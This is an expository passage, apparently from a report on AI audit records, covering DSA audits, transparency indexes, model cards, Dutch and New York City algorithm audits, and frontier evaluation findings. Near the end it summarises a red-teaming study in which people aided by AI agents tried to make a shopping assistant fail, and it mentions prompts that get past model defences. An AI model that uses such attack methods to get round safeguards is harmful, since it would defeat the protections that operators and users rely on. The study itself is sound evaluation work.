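The template has given the reports a similar structure, but auditors still work in different ways. KPMG (2025) found that most first-round reports had the same main parts, including the test procedures and conclusion for each article of the law. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared reports on eight platforms that influencers commonly use. All eight platforms must let users declare that a post is advertising, but the reports documented compliance with this duty in significantly different ways.

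*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The study examined how auditors had checked compliance with the rules on recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. The auditors' methods were inconsistent, and their assessments of AI systems lacked technical depth.

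Solarova and colleagues blame methods that auditors inherited from finance, such as reading policies, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These work well for an approval process that stays the same until somebody changes it, but less well for a recommender system that responds differently to each user. A company's account of such a system can also be wrong. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provided explanations would have missed this.

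Their remedy is to create automated accounts that behave like real users, including children, and record what the platform shows them. This would have caught TikTok's false explanations. It would also make good working papers more important, because small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result. An auditor who did not write down those choices could not defend the finding, and the platform could not check it.

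The regulation already allows auditors to test a platform's compliance directly, and its preamble recommends such tests for algorithmic systems. But its binding text requires them only where auditors have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. Otherwise, auditors can test the platform's internal controls and analyse its information. An auditor who has few doubts at the start can therefore run few direct tests. Requiring at least one direct test of every major algorithm would probably improve the audits more than adding another section to the template.

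An auditor that writes a critical report can also lose the next contract. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with BDO, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to pass them. The change at X could be an example, but companies also replace auditors for ordinary reasons such as price. If an auditor writes down its reasons for each negative conclusion, readers can check whether the next auditor addressed them or simply reached a different result.

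### Reporting forms for AI evaluations

Most outside tests of AI models have no compulsory template like the DSA's. In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed a voluntary one, the audit card. Its six headings cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is a checklist of the conditions under which evaluators work. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as a voluntary way for evaluators to show that they had baseline independence, access and transparency. It covers access to the AI system, data and documentation, but does not require access to the source code, the development process or the people who built the system.

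An evaluator with two days and an ordinary user's account could fill in an audit card honestly, and readers would see how little the results meant. The same evaluator would struggle to satisfy AEF-1, a standard that sets a minimum level of access. Evaluators could use both, but the card is more useful for interpreting a weak evaluation, and AEF-1 for deciding whether to accept a developer's terms.

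Describing the audit's methods and access does not replace a finding on each criterion. An evaluator could describe both perfectly and never state whether the model was safe enough for its intended use. Brundage and colleagues would include these findings by giving every frontier audit report the same structure, with the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

### When a conclusion lapses

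Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid. Companies constantly change their models, safeguards and surrounding software, and people change how they use the models, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. When a key assumption no longer holds, the finding should automatically stop counting as current.

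Suppose Larkfield releases version 1.5 of its tool, and an auditor finds that it met the four-fifths rule in June. That finding will remain true of June, but it may stop being a good reason for a customer to expect the same result in September. The auditor could write that the conclusion supports using version 1.5 with its current threshold, for similar jobs and applicants, and no longer applies if Larkfield changes the model or the threshold. The customer would then know to ask for a new test when version 1.6 arrives.

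Larkfield will know about a change first but has a reason to keep quiet, so the audit agreement should require it to report changes. The auditor could also compare hashes of the model and settings from time to time. The hashes would stay the same if the customer started using the tool for a different kind of job, so detecting that would require monitoring.

Like Gomez and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues propose checking different subjects at different frequencies, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A new software filter would then not invalidate a finding about the company's board. This could reduce the risk that conclusions about a frontier model lapse so often that nobody commissions audits.

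Expiry conditions could also discourage repairs, since a company might put off fixing a newly discovered weakness if changing a safeguard would end its certificate. Auditors could avoid this by letting the company make urgent safety fixes without losing the certificate, provided it recorded them and had them checked within a set time.

### Full or redacted publication

Lam and colleagues make the main case for publishing full audit reports. Many AI auditors sign confidentiality agreements and publish neither their results nor their methods. The companies then face little public pressure to improve, and nobody can tell which audit methods work. Readers who cannot check an audit must also trust the auditor instead of the company, so somebody else must then audit the auditor. Full reports would let researchers compare auditors and notice if one passed every company it audited.

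Redaction is most justified for details that would help someone do harm. A full report on a model's defences might contain prompts that still get past them, or test questions that developers could train on. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The DSA template asks for the name and email address of every audit team member, which the public does not need.

Even supporters of openness accept some redaction. Lam and colleagues require public disclosure "at least in some restricted form". Google publishes non-confidential versions of its DSA reports, including the *DSA Audit Report* (2025) for its app store, Google Play.

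These reasons justify withholding some evidence, but they seldom justify withholding the result. A company could nearly always publish the audit's scope, the version audited, the auditor's access, the criteria, the conclusion on each criterion and the conditions under which each conclusion lapses. An attacker could not learn how to defeat a safeguard from any of these. The report should also mark each redaction and give the reason for it. METR could do this only partly in its November 2026 reviews of Anthropic.

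Readers would still have to trust the auditor's reading of the hidden evidence. In financial auditing, official inspectors provide some check on that reading because they can see the working papers, which the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This body could check auditors' work only if they kept files that an experienced outsider could follow.

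## How completely organisations keep these records

Researchers studying record-keeping have mostly been able to count only documents that developers publish. Larkfield could publish nothing about its shortlisting tool and still keep excellent records for auditors, or it could publish a long model card with few records to support it. Low scores for public disclosure are therefore weak evidence about a company's internal records, but better evidence of what an auditor could use if the company refused to cooperate.

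### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of public disclosure covers foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used in training. Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

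The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Seven of the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' economic effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders could not tell how much of a high test score came from memorised answers.

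The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored a different set of companies, and not every company submitted its own report, as all had in 2024. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still ranked among the top three.

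Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute largely to effort. Willingness to take part probably matters too, since a company with little to disclose has less reason to do so. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy.

### AI agents

Developers publish less about the safety of agents than about their other features. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. They used public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). For the eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found none for 135 of 240 entries (56%).

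The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying language model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one each. Platforms for building business agents were missing the most, at 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat agents. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents but did not publish the method or the results. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

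They recorded "none found" when they could find no information and "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Auditors could usefully adopt this distinction. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so the entries may omit some safety tests. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, with ample information about what agents could do and much less about safety.

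### Model and system cards

Nearly every popular open-weight model (one that people can download and run themselves) now has a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found that 498 had cards, 376 had safety-specific fields, and 106 had policies on acceptable use.

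Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety keywords, which can show that a card mentions a subject but not that it says anything useful. They complain that many safety sections give general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test. The number of keywords depended mainly on who had developed the model. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so a customer cannot assume that a popular model is well documented.

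Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face model cards by whether each subject was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it difficult for an auditor to compare cards or search them automatically.

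The same researchers had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote, at a total cost of less than $3. The documentation lost 148 of 200 possible points on deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and 116 of 200 on child safety.

xAI was among the highest scorers in this exercise, at about 80%, although Wan and colleagues had put it in joint last place. Part of the explanation is that Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, while the Transparency Index also covers subjects such as data workers' pay and government contracts. The Index scored xAI on Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1. Human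 and automated grading may also have differed. An auditor who wants to know what a company has documented should look at the individual items, not the ranking.

Some widely used products have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a manual check of 14 image and video generators for information about child safety, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. Among the products that did, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The paper notes that a company may have safeguards it has not documented publicly.

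Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

### Training-data summaries under EU law

Most of these disclosures are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026.

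The search found four summaries under the Act, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. It also found a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as a summary under the Act. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Developers have no fixed place to publish, so the search could have missed some, but Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

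Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on 242 points. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%. In the section on whether the developer trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure how clearly and fully a developer filled in the template. The researchers could not check the answers against the training data.

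Open-weight releases have similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

The January search took place before the EU could enforce the duty. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A regulator can demand documents that the public never sees. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish public system cards from the private periodic reports that developers must send to regulators under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice.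 Those reports would not raise a developer's score on a transparency index that counts only public documents.

### The 2022 survey of 32,111 model cards

In the largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models (42.8%) on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Popular models were already much more likely to have a card, so the fact that nearly all of the top 500 models had one in 2026 is weak evidence of improvement.

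The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The most downloaded models also had longer cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 overall. Chae and colleagues later found that downloads did not predict documentation, but they compared only very popular models, so the two findings are compatible.

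Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote cards of about 600 words for them. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this explanation is weak because the holiday,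 on 24 November, fell within the three weeks after each upload. The experiment does not settle whether better cards increase downloads, and it did not measure whether anyone read the sections on limitations.

### Why developers leave records incomplete

Each of those cards took about 40 minutes to write, but running the safety tests and keeping track of the data for a card takes much longer.

In 2022, Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at one large technology company and asked them to answer datasheet questions about their own datasets. The practitioners usually documented their data in an ad hoc way. They often struggled to work out what a reader unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and they did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though responsible AI was the reason for asking them. Jiyoo Chang and Christine Custis interviewed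 practitioners in several kinds of organisation that year and found that teams need to settle why they are documenting as well as what to record and how. These small interview studies can identify obstacles but not how common each one is.

Mamirov and colleagues suggest further reasons for incomplete records, though they support these with argument, not measurement. Documentation competes with product releases for staff time. Engineers, safety teams and communications staff each have only part of the information and often work separately. Developers can choose among several overlapping formats, and they seldom face consequences for a poor record. Developers of closed models also fear that documentation will help their competitors.

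Legal risk gives companies another reason to be vague about training data. Wan and colleagues mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case. A developer worried about such claims might keep a full internal record and publish little of it, or might not make the record at all. Having no record is worse for auditors, because a confidentiality agreement can give them access to an unpublished one.

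### Prompts, automatic capture and drafts by language models

The practitioners in Heger's study wanted documentation to fit into the tools they already used and to be automated as far as possible. The 2022 survey contains some evidence that automation works. Software for building models had apparently written 542 of the 639 environmental sections (84.8%) from a standard template. Without it, that section would have been even less common. This approach suits facts that a program can measure, such as emissions, software versions and training settings. A program cannot record why a team rejected a dataset unless someone enters the reason.

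Prompts can help people complete these records. In 2023, Avinash Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It reminds them to complete a model card as they work, particularly the sections on ethics. A laboratory study suggested that the tool improved documentation, though study participants have fewer competing deadlines than a product team.

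Language models can also draft model cards and datasheets from research papers and code repositories, as Jiarui Liu and colleagues showed in 2024. But a draft can be only as complete as its sources, and a model may fill gaps with plausible text that the sources don't support. Wan and colleagues had a similar concern about the AI agents they used to look for company disclosures. The agents found useful information, but the researchers still checked every item by hand. A developer could do the same by linking each figure in a draft to the original test record and having the engineer who ran the test check it.

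Some evidence suggests that engineers benefit from fuller records. In 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. These engineers referred to it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others, though engineers without a datasheet noticed problems too. The exercise was small and did not test whether the engineers would have stopped a real product.

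### Missing records in two pilot audits

The best direct evidence here about internal records comes from two pilot audits by Benbouzid and colleagues. Both audited projects belonged to members of etami, the European research consortium that developed the audit procedure.

One audited system, which was almost ready for the market, recommended settings for a complex safety component, and an engineer chose from them. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine learning developer and the lead designer, but could not obtain the original data or all the models used in development, because some were no longer accessible. The system also did not log which recommendation the engineers chose, so nobody could check whether they were relying on it too much.

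The auditors narrowed the audit to the system's specification, its models and its use. They left out data management, partly on the grounds that the data came from an older system that had already received substantial scrutiny. They recommended logging the engineers' choices and sometimes shuffling the recommendations, to see whether engineers picked the top one even when a better one was further down. They also asked for documented thresholds for acceptable performance.

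The other project was GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. It watches the patient's face and stops if it detects pain. Researchers had already studied the project's ethics in depth, but the team had not yet produced enough records about its data and models for a full audit. The auditors sent a questionnaire and identified what the team should start recording. They suggested versioned datasheets and model cards adapted to the robot. They postponed questions about fairness until there was enough evidence to answer them.

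In both pilots, the auditors coloured a diagram of the life-cycle to show which stages they had examined. This helps stop readers from mistaking a partial audit for a complete one, but the paper's definitions of the colours conflict. The main text uses yellow for stages that were not relevant and white for those with missing records, while the captions describe the yellow stages as "expected but missing". Auditors who copy the idea should define each colour once and give the reason for every omission.

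Two projects within one consortium cannot show how often companies lack such records, but they illustrate two different problems. The robot team could still start keeping records, whereas the calibration team had lost access to some of its own. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend that auditors start talking to developers early and check whether a system has enough records to audit before planning the work.

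## How auditors and audited organisations use the records

Keeping good records takes staff time. The usual justification is that audits based on them make AI systems safer or fairer, an argument with four links:

1. The auditor obtains the records.
2. The records reveal faults.
3. The auditee corrects the faults.
4. Someone checks the corrections.

Larkfield's auditor might obtain the March logs and report the ratio of 0.75, but Larkfield might still change nothing. Even if each of the four steps succeeded in 80% of cases, only about 41% of audits would end in a correction that somebody had checked (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

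Records can help even without an auditor, as the datasheet helped the engineers in Karen Boyd's exercise. But a government that requires companies to keep records for audits is relying on every step in the process, including auditors' use of those records.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

A national audit office can usually demand documents, so it should have less trouble than a private auditor in obtaining records. A well-documented example is the Netherlands Court of Audit's audit of nine government algorithms, reported in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in 2021, in consultation with many government organisations. It then chose nine algorithms that were in use at the time, mainly for their risk and their impact on citizens and businesses (*An Audit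 of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022).

Three met every requirement. They assess whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates, and check benefit payments. The other six had various faults, many of which concerned records and control:

- Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.
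- The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.
- The identity office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.
- The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely.

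The government answered questions about the audit in October 2022, in a document that the lower house of parliament published as *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2022). It wrote that the Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards effective, and that the police had taken most of the other measures, such as periodic testing, but had not recorded them well enough. An auditor cannot give credit for unrecorded tests, but this means the police could have improved much of their rating by documenting what they already did, without improving the system.

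According to the same answers, when an official accepts a passport photograph that the algorithm rejected, the photograph and the official's reason stay on file for 16 years. An auditor could use these records to examine whether officials overrule the algorithm more often for some groups of applicants than for others.

The evidence on whether audited organisations correct problems is mixed. The Court reported that the state secretary for digitisation took immediate action, but it found the first reactions of the police and the migration directorate worrying. By October, the police were drawing up a list of further measures on every point the Court had raised. The justice ministry still questioned why the Court had classed the migration directorate's simple search algorithm as high-risk, but it accepted that outsourcing had not removed its responsibility and promised an impact analysis.

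The police were still using the Crime Anticipation System in June 2024, according to the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of its algorithms. A later version of the entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, records that the police decided to phase out the system from 1 December 2025 after one of their regular evaluations. The Court's audit may have contributed, but three and a half years had passed since the audit, and the entry links the decision to the police's own evaluation.

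The Court returned to the subject in *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024), which covered 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% were in the public register. Many of the systems were still experimental, and the Court did not re-audit the original nine, so the figures cannot show whether those nine improved. They suggest that better record-keeping had not spread far beyond the nine.

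### Auditors of recruitment tools

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several developers of AI recruitment tools with their agreement and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The office warned that such guesses were not accurate enough for monitoring bias. If a developer's bias statistics are based on these guesses, an auditor can learn very little from them, even when the set is complete.

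The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. This is better evidence that problems were corrected than most AI audits provide, but a company that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it. Companies that volunteer for an audit by their regulator are also probably more cooperative than average.

Private auditors often struggle to obtain records. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and other practitioners working under New York City's law on hiring tools, and reported in 2024 that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Most employers rent these tools from a vendor, so an employer that hires an auditor may not have the training data or access to the tool's inner workings.

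Auditors also lack tools for what comes after the evaluation. In a study separate from their work on audit trails, Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed several hundred audit tools. Many of the tools helped auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but practitioners had much less help with discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the results.

### What New York City makes employers publish

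*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) regulates automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, an employer using a tool covered by the law has had to hire an independent auditor for a yearly bias audit, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The summary gives selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, it gives the share of each group that scored above the median. It also gives each group's impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure, even if it doesn't fix the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

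The law's drafters expected that publishing audit results would lead applicants to avoid employers with poor results and lead employers to look for fairer tools. That could happen only if applicants could find and understand the audits.

### Why an employer's silence is ambiguous

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the students' findings. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted audit reports.

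Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found nothing were breaking the law. They give seven possible reasons for the missing documents. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have had an audit and chosen not to publish it, or it might send notices to applicants by email or post. It might also have put the documents somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

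Employers have wide freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A supermarket that ranked applicants mainly by Larkfield's score would need an audit, but a hotel that used the same tool and gave more weight to interviews might not. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart without knowing how each employer makes its decisions.

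Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Applicants might see that last reply as a success if it spares them a biased tool, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the tool are fairer.

Some employers probably hide bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students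 began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

Withholding a report may cost less than publishing it. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

### What the published bias audits reveal

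For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This is consistent with the nine low ratios in the earlier study, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. It also shows that employers disclose some unflattering results.

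The larger problem is that readers cannot tell how much to trust the ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditors left some applicants out of the calculation because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change a group's selection rate. If an employer selected *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* more applicants are unknown, the true rate could be as low as *s*/(*n* + *x*), if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if they all belong to it and were selected.

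Suppose Larkfield's tool shortlisted 17% of women (204 of 1,200) and 20% of men. The impact ratio is 0.85, which passes. Now suppose another 200 applicants did not give their sex. If all 200 were women and none were shortlisted, the women's rate would be 14.6% (204 of 1,400) and the ratio would be 0.73. If all 200 were women and all were shortlisted, the rate would be 28.9% (404 of 1,400) and the ratio would be 1.44.

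On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools fail the rule.

Other faults make the audits hard to use as evidence about a particular employer:

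- **Pooled data:** An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes little or none of its own data.
- **Test data:** About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some cases, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool behaves.
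- **Missing details:** In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. Without version numbers, they also could not tell whether a change between years came from a change in the tool.
- **Overwritten reports:** Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. The researchers lost one report this way of working because somebody removed it before they had saved a copy.

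Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 audits for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive run by the enforcement agency. An archive would stop employers from quietly replacing results, but it would not reveal which employers failed to submit a required audit. To address this, Wright and colleagues would require audits of any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer gives to its output.

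### The city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

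Published records are of limited use if the person checking them has no method for doing so. The department reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 possible violations, none of which a court has confirmed. The Comptroller found that the department had not used its "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

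The department also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. Even a working helpline would have had limited value, since most applicants cannot tell whether an employer used a tool that the law covers.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These would let the department see how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, suggests in the meantime that they have outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their bias audits. This might lead employers to fix faults, but legal privilege could also keep the record of those faults from a regulator.

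The Comptroller has also examined the city's own AI systems. City & State (2023) reported that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Three years later, the Comptroller found that the city still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies had become better at reporting or were using more tools.

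### How frontier developers respond to outside findings

The law in New York does not require employers to correct anything, and most evaluators of frontier models cannot require corrections either. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether companies publicly respond anyway. The researchers collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the findings in stages.

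| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models, in 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

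The last figure is 86% of the significant-risk findings. To count as a response, a company had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connect it to the finding. For example, if an evaluator reports that a model will help plan a cyberattack, announcing a new filter and crediting the report counts as a response, but only thanking the evaluator or releasing the filter without mentioning the report does not.

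A company could fail this strict test even after fixing the problem. Developers have reasons to repair a weakness quietly, since attackers could learn from an announcement where to look, and lawyers could use it as evidence that an earlier version was unsafe. A company might also have found the problem before the evaluator did, replaced the model for other reasons, or concluded that the evaluator was wrong. The 86% therefore measures missing public evidence and doesn't show that companies failed to act.

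The figure is still worrying. Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant risks would lack a proper response, and outsiders could not tell which ones. Nor does a public response to the 25 findings that received one prove that the risks were fixed, because a company can announce a filter that people easily get around. Someone would have to repeat the original test to find out.

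Casper and colleagues documented some use of the findings in government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case involved binding action. Birhane and colleagues had similarly found that only some earlier AI audits led to consequences such as a product recall, a redesign or a new regulation.

An evaluator with a close relationship to a company can get it to make corrections. METR, for example, got Anthropic to revise its 2025 risk report, though this corrected the document and not the model.

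### What practitioners need before they act

Companies may fail to act partly because the people responsible for a product can do little with the report they receive. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) followed records from the people who made them to the people who would have to use them. Their subject was a shopping assistant, an AI system that recommends products in conversation. The work was closer to red-teaming than to an audit against fixed criteria.

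In the first part, 71 people tried to make the assistant fail, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested scenarios, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a broader range of attacks. But the auditors often accepted the agents' judgments and draft reports with few changes.

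In the second part, four practitioners who work on responsible AI looked through the combined results on a dashboard and thought aloud as they did so. A list of failures was not enough for them. They wanted three further kinds of information:

- **Coverage:** They needed to know what the auditors had tested and what they had left out. Ten failures involving medicines might mean that medicines are the weak point, or only that most auditors asked about medicines.
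- **Reproducible attacks:** They needed the full sequence of messages that led to a failure, so that they could repeat it after making a repair.
- **Checks on the auditing agents:** They treated the agents as systems that also need evaluation and maintenance. If an agent wrongly flags harmless answers, a product team could waste weeks on them.

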